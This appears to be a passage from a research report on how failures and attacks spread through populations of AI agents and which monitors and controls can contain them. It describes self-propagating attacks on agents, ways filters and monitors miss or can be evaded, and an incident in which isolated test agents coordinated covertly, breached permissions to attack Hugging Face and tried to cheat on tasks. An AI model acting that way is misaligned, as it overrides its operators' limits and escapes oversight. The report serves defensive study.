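The CME's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far. In 2010, the limit for the E-Mini was 6 index points in either direction, or a little over half a percent. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not carry out any of them. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

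A trading halt stops further rounds for a while, which gives people time to check their data and buyers time to return. If enough buyers return, the gain is lower when trading resumes. Otherwise, the loop can start again, because the halt does not directly reduce the gain.

After the crash, SEC staff worked with the exchanges and FINRA to introduce trial trading halts for individual stocks. According to MarketWatch, a stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes on every US market. The trial covered companies in the S&P 500 from June 2010 and about 1,000 large companies from September. The industry later replaced it with price bands, which block trades outside a moving range and halt a stock if its price stays at the edge of that range.

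Market-wide halts existed in 2010, but the crash did not trigger any. Regulators and exchanges have since lowered the thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 within a day now stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges carry out these halts under SEC-approved rules. Every market stops together, so traders cannot move their orders elsewhere.

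### Evidence for and against halts

The E-Mini's recovery is good evidence that even a very short halt can help. The price began to rise within seconds of the pause, although the large seller kept selling. But this is only one case, and low prices might have attracted buyers even without the pause.

The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days during the Covid-19 panic. The drop never reached the 13% threshold. One would expect this if the halts worked, but it doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without them.

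Critics object that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. In the delivery example, suppose 40 agents learn that the supplier will stop taking orders if delays reach a certain level. If each agent's reaction to a delay then adds 2.6% of that delay instead of 2%, the gain rises from 0.8 to 1.04, and the prospect of a halt has made a safe population unsafe.

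Something like this may have happened in China in January 2016. Regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the 15-minute halt, and regulators suspended the rule the same day. Traders may have rushed to sell before the market closed, or they may simply have been as worried as they were before the halt.

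The Chinese thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, while the first two American ones are 6 apart. A wider gap gives traders less reason to expect a second halt soon. Clear rules also help. After the Flash Crash, traders told US regulators that not knowing which trades the exchanges would cancel had affected their willingness to trade.

Any halt also requires an operator that can stop everyone at once. An exchange can do this because all orders pass through it, but it is less clear who could stop AI agents that deal directly with each other.

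### Language models in markets and fisheries

In Fish and colleagues' simulated market, GPT-4 agents answered a competitor's price cut with a cut about a tenth as large. At that gain of about 0.1 per reply, a price war between two such agents would die out almost at once. Agents with other instructions or models could react much more strongly.

In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, high prices persisted with two or three patient sellers but almost disappeared with five. A company that had tested only two or three agents would have badly mispredicted how five would behave, although this was not a runaway loop. The result also suggests that multiplying one agent's response by the number of agents is too simple for language models, which may react differently when they have more competitors.

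A shared resource can have a high gain before any agent reacts. In the GovSim fishery, a full lake of 100 units can supply 50 a round forever, because the remaining fish double. If the agents take 60 once and then return to 50, the lake falls to 80 units, then 60, then 20, and the next catch empties it. The shortfall from 100 doubles every round, so the gain is 2.

The agents can save the lake only if, as a group, they cut their catch by more than half of the shortfall, which brings the gain below 1. After one catch of 60, for example, the lake is 20 units short, so they must take fewer than 40 units in the next round. In the original GovSim experiments, agents often did the reverse, and the newer models in Rehm's version didn't reliably make the correction either.

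### The loop in the Careful Adoption guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a feedback loop in their scenario for structural risks. An organisation runs agents that plan tasks, retrieve information and carry out actions. A small flaw in how it coordinates them leads the agents to replan repeatedly and hand each other unclear subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources. Some operations then fail, agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true. Finally, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which compromises another agent.

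The gain here is the average number of new unclear subtasks that each unclear subtask produces. If the gain is 0.9, one unclear subtask leads on average to ten in total, including itself, before the chain ends. If it is 1.1, the number in each round grows almost sevenfold over 20 rounds. The gain may also rise over time, because agents on an overloaded system wait longer, give up and try again.

In both the scenario and the Flash Crash, the participants misread a side effect of their own activity. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, and the agents treat invented results as information. The agencies conclude that such failures emerge "not from a single bug", although their scenario begins with a flaw. Both can be true, because repairing the flaw would prevent this episode, but another unclear task could start the same loop as long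 as the gain stays above 1.

One organisation owns all the agents in the scenario, so it can change how they hand over work. The agencies recommend explicit limits on autonomous planning and a ban on unapproved delegation that has no expiry time. These controls directly reduce the gain. If each unclear subtask would produce 1.2 new ones and the system refuses one hand-off in three, the gain falls to 0.8 and the loop fades.

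### Which controls reduce the gain

The delivery example lets readers compare the guidance's more general controls. The table starts with 60 agents and a 100-minute delay.

| Control | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3,834 minutes after 20 days |
| Rate limit: each agent may add at most 10 minutes a day | 1.2 until agents reach the limit | 600 minutes from day 10 onwards |
| Anomaly detection: everything stops when an agent tries to add more than 6 minutes | 1.2 until the stop | Stop on day 7, at 358 minutes |
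| Isolation: two groups of 30 with separate suppliers | 0.6 | Less than 1 minute after 10 days |

The rate limit prevents the worst outcome, but it doesn't bring deliveries back to normal. Once the delay reaches 600 minutes, each agent would add 12 minutes without the limit. With it, each adds 10, so the 60 agents together keep the delay at 600. A stricter limit would only make the delay settle at a lower level.

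Rate limits can reduce the gain if they make agents react less often. If only half of the agents are allowed to respond on any given day, and they don't make up for the days they missed, the gain falls to 0.6. The agencies recommend rate limits mainly to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, so an organisation that wanted to reduce the gain would have to design its limits for that purpose.

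Of the measures in the table, isolation works best because it splits the loop. For it to work, the groups must react to separate signals. If two groups have separate networks and credentials but still buy from the same supplier, the gain remains 1.2. Isolation can also do harm by cutting a group off from others that would steady it. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right about the Flash Crash, the large seller suffered because buyers in related markets no longer reached the market where it was selling.

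### Why a baseline from 40 agents misleads at 60

Anomaly detection responds late because it triggers only after something looks abnormal. Suppose an organisation learned its baseline of normal behaviour with 40 agents, when the longest delay was 100 minutes and no single agent added more than 2 minutes. With 60 agents, a seemingly cautious alert that triggers when one agent adds 6 minutes, three times the baseline maximum, goes off on day 7, when the overall delay has already more than tripled.

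A baseline that records how strongly each agent responds would be even less useful. Each agent's response to a delay is still 2% of that delay, so the alert would never go off. The fast traders in the Flash Crash would have passed the same kind of check. The detector would also have learned from a system of 40 agents that delays go away without intervention, which is no longer true.

Monitoring the gain would be better. An organisation can divide each day's delay by the previous day's and set off an alert when the ratio stays above 0.9, for example. With 60 agents, the ratio is 1.2 on the first day, and after three days the delay is still only 173 minutes. Real data contain other disturbances, so the organisation would need several rounds to be confident. In a market where a round takes less than a second, an automatic system would have to act on the result.

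An organisation can also measure the gain before it becomes dangerous. The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each step, and an organisation could increase the number of agents in the same way. After each addition, it could create a small, harmless delay and time how long the delay takes to halve. The delay would halve in about three days with 40 agents and almost seven with 45, which is a good reason to stop adding agents well before there are 50.

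## How errors and attacks spread through networks of agents

Feedback loops work through a shared signal, but errors and attacks can also pass directly from one agent to another in a message, a file or a shared document. Security controls work best against this kind of spread, because the harm has a source and travels along connections that somebody can filter or cut. A simple model from epidemiology shows that controls can contain the spread without stopping every transmission.

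### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of agents that one affected agent goes on to affect while most others are still unaffected. It is analogous to the gain in a feedback loop. In the simplest case, it equals the number of contacts an affected agent has before someone corrects it, multiplied by the chance that each contact passes the problem on.

Suppose one factory's purchasing agent wrongly concludes that a machine part is going out of production and tells other factories' agents. Each misled agent contacts 20 others before anyone corrects it, and each contact has an 8% chance of believing the report and repeating it. The reproduction number, which is the average number of agents each misled agent goes on to mislead, is 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, so the false report spreads. In a large population, the tenth round alone would mislead about 110 agents. If the chance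 of transmission were halved to 4% everywhere, the reproduction number would be 0.8, and the report would mislead five agents on average, including the first, before dying out.

A number above 1 makes an outbreak possible but not certain. In this example, the first agent convinces nobody 19% of the time, and about a third of such reports would die out by chance. Growth also slows once most of an agent's contacts have already heard the report.

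How quickly an error is corrected also affects how far it spreads. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of contacts from how often an affected agent passes material on and how soon it recovers or someone stops it. An agent that makes two contacts a day and goes uncorrected for ten days makes 20 contacts. If its owner finds the error in five days, it makes only 10, and the reproduction number falls to 0.8 without any change to the filters or the network.

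### How many operators must adopt a control

When the agents have many owners, nobody can halve the chance of transmission everywhere. Suppose instead that some operators install a control that blocks transmission completely, and that each contact is equally likely to be with any agent, which epidemiologists call random mixing. If a share p of the agents has the control, the reproduction number falls to 1.6 × (1 − p), which is below 1 when p is more than 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%.

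A weaker control needs more adopters. If it only halves an agent's chance of accepting the false report, the reproduction number is 1.6 × (1 − p/2), where p is the share of agents with the control, and p must exceed 75% to bring that number below 1. If adopters also screen what they send, and this halves their chance of passing the report on, the threshold drops to 50%.

These results are encouraging for security controls. The report would still die out if more than 60% of operators did nothing, as long as the rest blocked it completely. Weak controls can also be enough when combined. Removing a quarter of all contacts lowers the reproduction number to 1.2, and a filter that stops a fifth of transmissions lowers it to 1.28. Neither would stop the spread alone, but together they lower the number to 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1.

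The share of agents that must adopt a control rises quickly if the problem spreads more easily. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32 for one self-propagating attack. At that rate, a control that blocked transmission completely would need more than 95% of agents to adopt it to stop the spread, and one that halved transmission would fail even if every agent had it. The projection assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that an affected agent has only a 5% chance per cycle of becoming clean again. If operators cleaned half of the affected agents in each cycle, the same formula would give a reproduction number of roughly 1.5 to 2.4.

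### Why highly connected agents change the thresholds

Real agents don't mix at random. A supplier's agent may deal with hundreds of customers, while a customer's agent deals with a few suppliers.

Suppose a tenth of the agents are hubs with 110 contacts each, and the rest have 10. The average is still 20, but hubs account for 55% of all contacts, so the false report soon reaches a hub. An agent that receives the report has 65 contacts on average (0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10). The reproduction number is therefore 65 × 0.08 = 5.2, more than three times the previous figure.

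| Control and adopters | Share needed if every agent has 20 contacts | Share needed if a tenth are hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete block, random adopters | 37.5% | 81% |
| Complete block, hubs adopt first | – | 8.7% |
| Half the chance of accepting, random adopters | 75% | Fails even at 100% |
| Half the chance of accepting and of passing on, random adopters | 50% | Fails even at 100% |

Hubs make random adoption much less effective and targeted adoption much more effective. A complete block on fewer than 9% of the agents would be enough if they were all hubs. An organisation would first have to identify the hubs, which could be difficult because a hub may connect companies that know nothing about each other.

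Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for hubs in a study of conventions, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, using response patterns taken from four language models. Once the population had settled on one word, the researchers planted agents that always insisted on the other. In the network with the strongest hubs, the median share of planted agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions.

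An agent usually switches conventions only after meeting several dissenters, so a convention spreads differently from a false report, and the percentages can't be put into the reproduction-number formula. They do show that a test in which every agent can meet every other will miss the advantage of a well-placed attacker. The planted agents didn't need to break into another agent or send it anything unusual, so a filter for malicious content would have found nothing.

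### Early experiments with rewritten articles and harmful images

In an early experiment on ordinary errors, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

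If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining answers, which an editor might accept in a single rewrite. The models are long out of date, and some of the wrong answers may reflect details that a shorter or funnier version reasonably left out. The experiment still clearly shows how damage can build up unintentionally when no single step looks alarming.

The reproduction number doesn't describe this case well, because each version had only one successor, so errors accumulated along a chain rather than spreading to more and more agents. Checking each version against the original article would have helped, but limiting the number of contacts would not have.

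Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Gu and colleagues simulated a deliberate attack on up to a million agents that could process images. The study found that one harmful image could spread to the whole network through routine interactions, and that the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles each round, for example, the image reaches a thousand agents in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. A larger network therefore gives a security team very little extra time to respond.

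### Measurements from 2026

More recent experiments allow a direct check of the model. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave one of six grok-4.3 agents a false claim and counted how many of its contacts adopted the claim. The experiments covered 36 tasks and three networks.

| Contacts per agent | Share of contacts that adopted the claim | Further agents affected directly |
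|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1.667 |

The share of contacted agents that adopted the claim stayed at one third, so the number of affected agents rose in proportion to the number of contacts, as the model predicts. Six agents are too few for a large outbreak, because with five contacts each, every agent heard the claim in the first round. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, a third of the other agents in that network adopted the claim, so a reproduction number above 1 did not lead to continued growth.

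*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an attack spreads through documents by simulating groups of people who asked their personal assistants to read and write shared files. The assistants had separate memories and could not message each other. In simulations that started with 30 assistants and three harmful documents, each assistant affected early on went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attack eventually reached 60–80% of the assistants when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and a larger share with the other three models.

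If assistants adopted a complete block at random, between 23% and 52% of them would need it to stop spread at those rates. But the spread was very uneven. About 53% of affected assistants affected no others, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Screening the most widely read documents first could therefore prevent much of the spread with less effort than screening everything.

The documents also outlasted the assistants' mistakes. One document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Clearing an affected assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could read the same document again.

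The simulations probably favoured the attack. All assistants in a run used the same model, and the software did not screen what they stored in memory. The researchers had also tuned the attack to that model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. A group of assistants running different models with ordinary safeguards would be harder to attack, but the result shows that agents are not isolated just because they have separate memories and cannot message each other directly.

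Wu and colleagues studied the chance of transmission more closely by testing four model set-ups on 20 tasks, first with legitimate instructions and then with a work history in which another agent was about to take a prohibited action. The models carried out a harmful action in 0–5% of tasks with legitimate instructions and 40–95% of tasks with the inherited history. They were also more likely to continue the harmful work than to obey a direct request for the same action.

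An agent can therefore look safe when a company tests it alone, yet be very likely to continue something harmful another agent has started. The experiment covers only one exposure, using histories the researchers prepared with a modified model. It doesn't show whether an affected agent would pass the problem on, so Wu and colleagues do not claim to have observed an epidemic.

### The cost of cutting contacts

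Cutting contacts reduces the reproduction number, but the contacts usually serve a purpose. Niu and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a calculation for 32 agents. Each agent forms its own opinion, which is right 65% of the time, and then takes a majority vote with its contacts. If the opinions are independent, an agent needs at least 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time.

An error spreads more easily when each agent has more contacts. If each contact exposes an agent to an error at a rate of 0.12, and a third of exposed agents adopt it, the reproduction number is 0.64 with 16 contacts, the fewest that make the network accurate enough. It reaches 1 with 25 contacts, so a designer can choose any number in between. If two thirds of exposed agents adopt the error, the reproduction number is already 1.28 with 16 contacts, and no network can be accurate enough while keeping it below 1.

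So when accuracy depends on agents comparing opinions, making each agent less likely to believe an error is better than cutting its contacts with other agents. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of extra contacts, though, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes.

However, extra contacts don't increase the reproduction number if an affected agent can send only a fixed number of messages, because it divides the same messages among more recipients. In the factories' example, an agent that could send only 12 messages before somebody corrected it would have a reproduction number of 12 × 0.08 = 0.96, whether it had 20 contacts or 200. The rate limits in the official guidance could work this way if operators set them per sender and low enough, though they would also delay true and useful messages.

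### Which part of the model each control changes

The Careful Adoption guidance contains controls for every part of the model, although the agencies do not present them in these terms.

| Control | What it reduces | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Contacts | Anything sent over the remaining connections |
| Registry of trusted agents | Contacts with unlisted agents | Errors and attacks from listed agents |
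| Input filtering | Chance of transmission | Plausible errors and unfamiliar attacks |
| Signing and integrity checks | Transmission by impostors or through altered messages | False messages from genuine senders |
| Automatic restrictions and rollback | Time during which an agent can affect others | Whatever it sent before detection |

Segmentation is the most general of these controls because it works on both errors and attacks without having to recognise either. In the example, cutting each agent's contacts from 20 to 12 would be enough. However, it is hard to make sure that the separation is real. Wu and colleagues examined public set-ups for testing agents and found that one tool's default settings let two supposedly separate environments exchange data. Another tool blocked the same test by putting the environments on separate networks.

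A registry helps to the extent that unlisted agents cause the problem. If 5 of the 20 contacts are with unlisted agents, refusing them lowers the reproduction number to 1.2. If all 20 are with agents of known business partners, the registry makes no difference.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies acknowledge that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Such controls can still stop an outbreak if enough agents have them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an off-the-shelf classifier that checked whether an instruction came from someone other than the user caught all the harmful memories from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the classifier might evade it, and a filter that looks for instructions isn't designed to catch a false statement about a machine part.

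For such statements, the agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against multiple sources is more useful, but the sources have to be independent. Three agents that all got their information about the part from the same fourth agent count as one source.

### What a digital signature proves

An agent signs a message by using a secret key to compute a code from the text. The recipient uses the matching public key to check that the code was made from that text with the sender's key. The check fails if someone changes even one character on the way or signs with a different key.

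Suppose a supplier is still making a part. One agent signs the message "The part is still in production" and another signs "The part is going out of production". Both signatures are valid, because the check uses only the text, the code and the key, and doesn't depend on what the supplier is doing. An agent that an attacker has taken over can also produce valid signatures, as long as it still has access to its key.

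The effect of signing on the reproduction number therefore depends on where the harmful messages come from. If impostors account for a quarter of the transmissions, blocking them lowers the number from 1.6 to 1.2, but the number stays at 1.6 if genuine agents send all the harmful messages. Signing could increase it if recipients take a valid signature as a reason to believe a message's contents.

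Signatures are more useful after someone discovers the error. They show who sent the false report, so an investigator can trace it to its source and warn the other recipients. This shortens how long the report spreads, provided the agents have kept their messages and their owners are willing to share them.

### Why operators buy too little protection

Whether enough operators adopt these controls depends partly on who benefits. Suppose a filter costs a factory £1,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance that a false report misleads its agent from 20% to 10%. If a misled agent costs the factory £6,000, the filter saves it £600 a year on average, so a factory that considers only its own costs won't buy it.

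But each misled agent also misleads 1.6 others. By preventing that, the filter saves other factories about 0.1 × 1.6 × £6,000 = £960, not counting any agents those would mislead in turn. The total benefit is £1,560, well above the price, but most of it goes to factories that didn't pay.

Each factory that adopts a filter lowers the risk for the others, which gives the remaining factories less reason to pay for one. If adoption passed the threshold, false reports would die out on their own, and the next factory would gain almost nothing from a filter. Voluntary adoption is therefore likely to stop short of the threshold, even if every factory would be better off above it.

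Filters on outgoing messages are the hardest for an agent's owner to justify, because they protect only the recipients. Owners have a stronger reason to protect hubs, since an agent with 110 contacts is about 11 times as exposed as one with 10. A misled hub also reaches 11 times as many others. As long as the risks are small, protecting the hub is worth about 11 times as much to its owner as protecting the smaller agent is to its own, and about 121 times as much to everyone else.

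The Careful Adoption guidance tells each organisation to align its measures with its own security model and attitude to risk. This is sensible for a single organisation, but an organisation that follows it has no particular reason to take the £960 into account. As with the commons, a company that owns all the agents does not face this problem.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Even when one organisation owns all the agents in a network, it can fail to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident that began during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and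 data.

This was an isolation failure. The agents communicated through a shared internal service that, as METR understands it, was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. A registry or signatures would not have solved this, because the agents were genuine and OpenAI had given them access to the service.

Whether the attack was also an emergent failure depends on how strictly the term is defined. By the strict definition it was not, because an investigator can point to individual agents that breached their permissions by joining the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which is close to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency.

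The incident is best described as an isolation failure that allowed many individual breaches to combine. It also doesn't fit the reproduction-number model neatly. Agents could find the board on their own and read what others had left there, so the incident could spread without one agent contacting the next.

Better isolation would probably have prevented the joint attack, but the agents would still have had a reason to look for help. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat before they found the board.

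## Can a security control prevent an emergent failure?

Controls that stop errors and attacks from spreading would not have helped in the parts shortage, where nothing passed from one agent to another. The case against using security controls for failures of this kind has four premises:

1. A security control permits or blocks actions at a boundary that someone owns.
2. In an emergent failure, every action is within the agent's permissions.
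3. A control that judges actions one by one therefore cannot tell the failure from normal operation.
4. Nobody owns the boundary of an open population, meaning one that agents from any owner can join.

If all four hold, it seems to follow that security controls cannot prevent emergent failures.

The argument has some appeal because it applies to more than shortages. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would never spread misinformation on their own but together amplify a false belief in a cascade, so checking each agent individually would reveal nothing to block.

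The second premise, however, covers only the permissions in force when the failure happened, while the conclusion covers any control that someone might introduce. A cap of three parts per customer would have put an order for ten outside the agent's permissions and prevented the shortage. Defending the conclusion would require showing that no control could enforce the necessary rule, that nobody could have written it in time, or that nobody was in a position to impose it.

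### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a precise account of which rules a control can enforce by watching a program's steps as they happen and stopping the program if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do the checks an operating system makes before it opens a file.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and nothing later can undo it. One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Each action is harmless alone, and the violation occurs when the program sends its first message after reading a file. To enforce the rule, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

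Monitors have memory, so they can judge an action in light of earlier ones. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's approach to AI agents and considers an assistant that may transfer only a limited sum to any recipient in a day. If the limit is £1,000 and the assistant attempts three £400 transfers to the same recipient in a day, each is under the limit, but a monitor that keeps a running total will block the third. Ray notes that ordinary caps, quotas and rate limits use counters of this kind.

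*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which, in 22 of 60 runs, an agent took steps that were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's request made no measurable difference. A guard that kept track of earlier steps and checked how they combined eliminated the violations.

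A monitor that can only halt things also cannot make anything good happen. Schneider describes a seller that has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it delivers, but it can't force the seller to deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing.

Much miscoordination has no definite moment of failure. When two agents wait for each other forever, for example, either might still proceed at any point. An operator can set a timeout after which the monitor intervenes, but stopping both agents leaves their job undone.

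Some availability rules have the same problem. "No user waits forever" is not a safety property, because a wait of any length might still end. "No user waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock.

Schneider's proof concerns computer systems in general, and he did not discuss populations of AI agents. Extending his result to them is reasonable because one can treat all the agents as one large system, but the extension depends on how much of that system a monitor can see.

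### One monitor for all agents, or one for each

A cap on the agents' total load is a safety property for a monitor that sees every agent, because the monitor can detect a violation at the first request above the cap. A web service that refuses everything over 10,000 requests a minute enforces this kind of cap. The cap is much harder to enforce if each agent has its own monitor and the monitors can't communicate.

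Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their separate rules and nothing more. He considered this an advantage, because an organisation can build a complicated policy from simple ones and let each machine enforce its own part. But if each monitor sees only its own agent, a cap on the agents' combined total has to be divided into a limit for each agent that doesn't depend on what the others do. All the agents might reach their limits at once, so the limits must add up to no more than the cap.

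*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the drawback of fixed limits with a company that has ten hosting centres and wants to limit a service's traffic to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If it allows 100 Mbps at each centre, the total could reach 1,000. If it allows 10 at each, the total stays within the limit, but a busy centre cannot use the capacity that quiet ones leave unused. Suppose one centre needs 70 Mbps and the other nine need 2 each. The total demand is 88, which is below the limit, but the centres would carry only 28 and refuse the remaining 60.

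The loss can be worse when the danger lies in a combination of actions. Suppose two agents each manage one server, and a website goes down only if both servers restart at the same time. If each agent has a separate monitor, that monitor must account for anything the other agent might do, so it can never permit a restart. The server setup has the same structure as an example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026).

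| First agent | Second agent | Website | One central monitor | Separate monitors | Separate monitors, if the second agent commits to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | Up | Permits | Permit | Permit |
| Restarts | Waits | Up | Permits | Block | Permit |
| Waits | Restarts | Up | Permits | Block | Block |
| Restarts | Restarts | Down | Blocks | Block | Block |

The separate monitors keep the website up, but neither server gets an update that requires a restart. A commitment by one agent recovers part of this loss. Adalat and colleagues check all the commitments together in advance, so each agent can rely on the others and the system needs no central monitor while it runs. However, their agents share a single reward and have no reason to break a commitment. By contrast, a factory that had promised to order three parts would have been better protected by ordering ten.

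*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that certifying each agent and admitting only the safe ones cannot work in general, because any list of approved agents that includes both members of every safe pair also includes both members of some unsafe pair. In the server example, an agent that always restarts is safe with a partner that always waits, so the list has to include both. But then it also approves two agents that always restart, and together they take the website down.

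Monitors can also share information. Raghavan and colleagues built traffic limiters that regularly exchange measurements of demand. In one version, if total demand is 125 Mbps and the limit is 100 Mbps, every limiter drops a fifth of its traffic. Another version kept traffic close to a 50 Mbps limit with as many as 490 limiters. The researchers acknowledge that no such system can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because information about a change takes time to travel.

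That delay would matter in the parts shortage, where the first hundred orders emptied the warehouse. If the orders had arrived within seconds and the factories' monitors had exchanged totals only once a minute, the totals would have come too late. The limiters also relied on each other's figures, and factories competing for the same parts would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

Some rules can be enforced without observing every agent. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) calls a safety property local if enforcing it within each group of communicating agents is enough to enforce it everywhere. Collision avoidance is an example because two delivery robots can collide only when they are close, and robots that are close can usually communicate. The supplier's stock is different because any two factories affect each other through it, however far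 apart they are.

### Rules that depend on more than one run

Even a monitor that covers every agent records only what happens, and some rules also depend on what else could have happened. Clarkson and Schneider named these rules in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of runs that a system can produce, whereas a safety property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable.

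One of their examples is the rule that a system's average response time across all its runs must stay below one second. If 99 runs take half a second each and one takes 20 seconds, the average is about 0.7 seconds and the system complies. Nobody could tell from the slow run alone whether the system had broken the rule. An operator could instead limit every response to one second, which is a safety property, but the slow run would then violate the new rule even though the original allowed it.

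For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to show a violation. Pandey et al. describe an assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free, but its answers must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the calendar has the same free slots in two runs, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first run and a confidential job interview in the second. If the assistant offers different times in the two runs, it is leaking information about the interview, even though each set of offers looks normal on its own.

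Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these leaks. Any single run could have come from a well-behaved assistant, so flagging one would risk a false alarm. The monitor could block every message sent after the assistant has read the private part of the calendar, but that would make the assistant nearly useless.

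They also tried this with nine language models as judges. When given the actions one at a time, the models approved almost all of them, but they flagged the problem when given both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs.

Their proof is about a single agent. With many agents, comparing agents within a run can be confused with comparing runs. The three hundred orders all occur in one run of the market, so a monitor that sees them all can add them up without knowing about other possible runs. Fairness, efficiency and collusion are harder to judge because they depend on what would have happened under different circumstances. Neither of the two papers discusses markets of AI agents, so the following application of hyperproperties to these three cases is an inference from the papers.

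Suppose a supplier must treat identical orders the same way, whoever sends them. If two factories send the same order at the same moment and only one gets its parts, an auditor can see the unfairness in a single run. But the stock usually changes between orders, so the circumstances differ. The auditor then needs a second run, with the same order and stock but a different customer, to see whether the supplier's agent would have answered differently.

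Whether a contract is efficient depends on what else the parties could have agreed to. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 73 inefficient contracts in their experiments because they knew both sides' private figures. With those figures, a monitor could calculate the better contract without rerunning the negotiation. But the figures would not appear in a normal log, and each side has a reason to hide them. There is also no definite moment when an inefficient contract becomes a violation, because the parties could still renegotiate.

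Collusion is the hardest of the three to recognise from the outside. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.92 every week. That might be the competitive price if their costs have risen. But if each avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to retaliate, they are colluding. An observer sees the same prices in both cases and can't see how one seller would respond to a price cut, because neither makes one.

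A regulator could try to avoid the question by requiring that no seller's price depend on its competitor's past prices. Comparing the seller's price in two runs, with the same costs and demand but different past competitor prices, would be enough to catch a violation. But the rule would also forbid a seller from matching a competitor's price cut, which customers want it to do.

### Running the same agent twice

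AI agents are easier to test than human managers here because a tester can copy them. The owner of a pricing agent can show one copy a price cut that never happened and compare its response with another copy's. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they rewound their simulated market and changed an agent's notes. Clarkson and Schneider provide a theoretical basis for such tests. They prove that if a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation of a rule, the rule can be rewritten as an ordinary safety property of that many copies running side by side.

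This weakens the first premise, because security involves more than blocking actions at a boundary. Schneider's proof excludes tools that analyse a program before it runs, since they can consider runs that never take place. Security teams routinely use such tools, and testing two copies of an agent for signs of collusion would be a similar kind of check.

The results would be less certain than a blocked request, though. Language models respond somewhat randomly, and Pandey and colleagues prove that even comparing runs of such agents provides only statistical evidence. Suppose a pricing agent keeps its price low in 50% of runs after an ordinary week and in 60% of runs after a competitor's price cut. A tester would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is feasible before a release but would be far too slow for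 checking each price as the agent sets it. The owner can also copy only its own agent, so it would learn how that agent reacts to a competitor but not how the competitor reacts.

### Rewriting the rules after each failure

An organisation can tighten its permissions after a failure, even if they allowed every action involved. Organisations do this after most security incidents, and the supplier could do the same by adding its cap of three parts.

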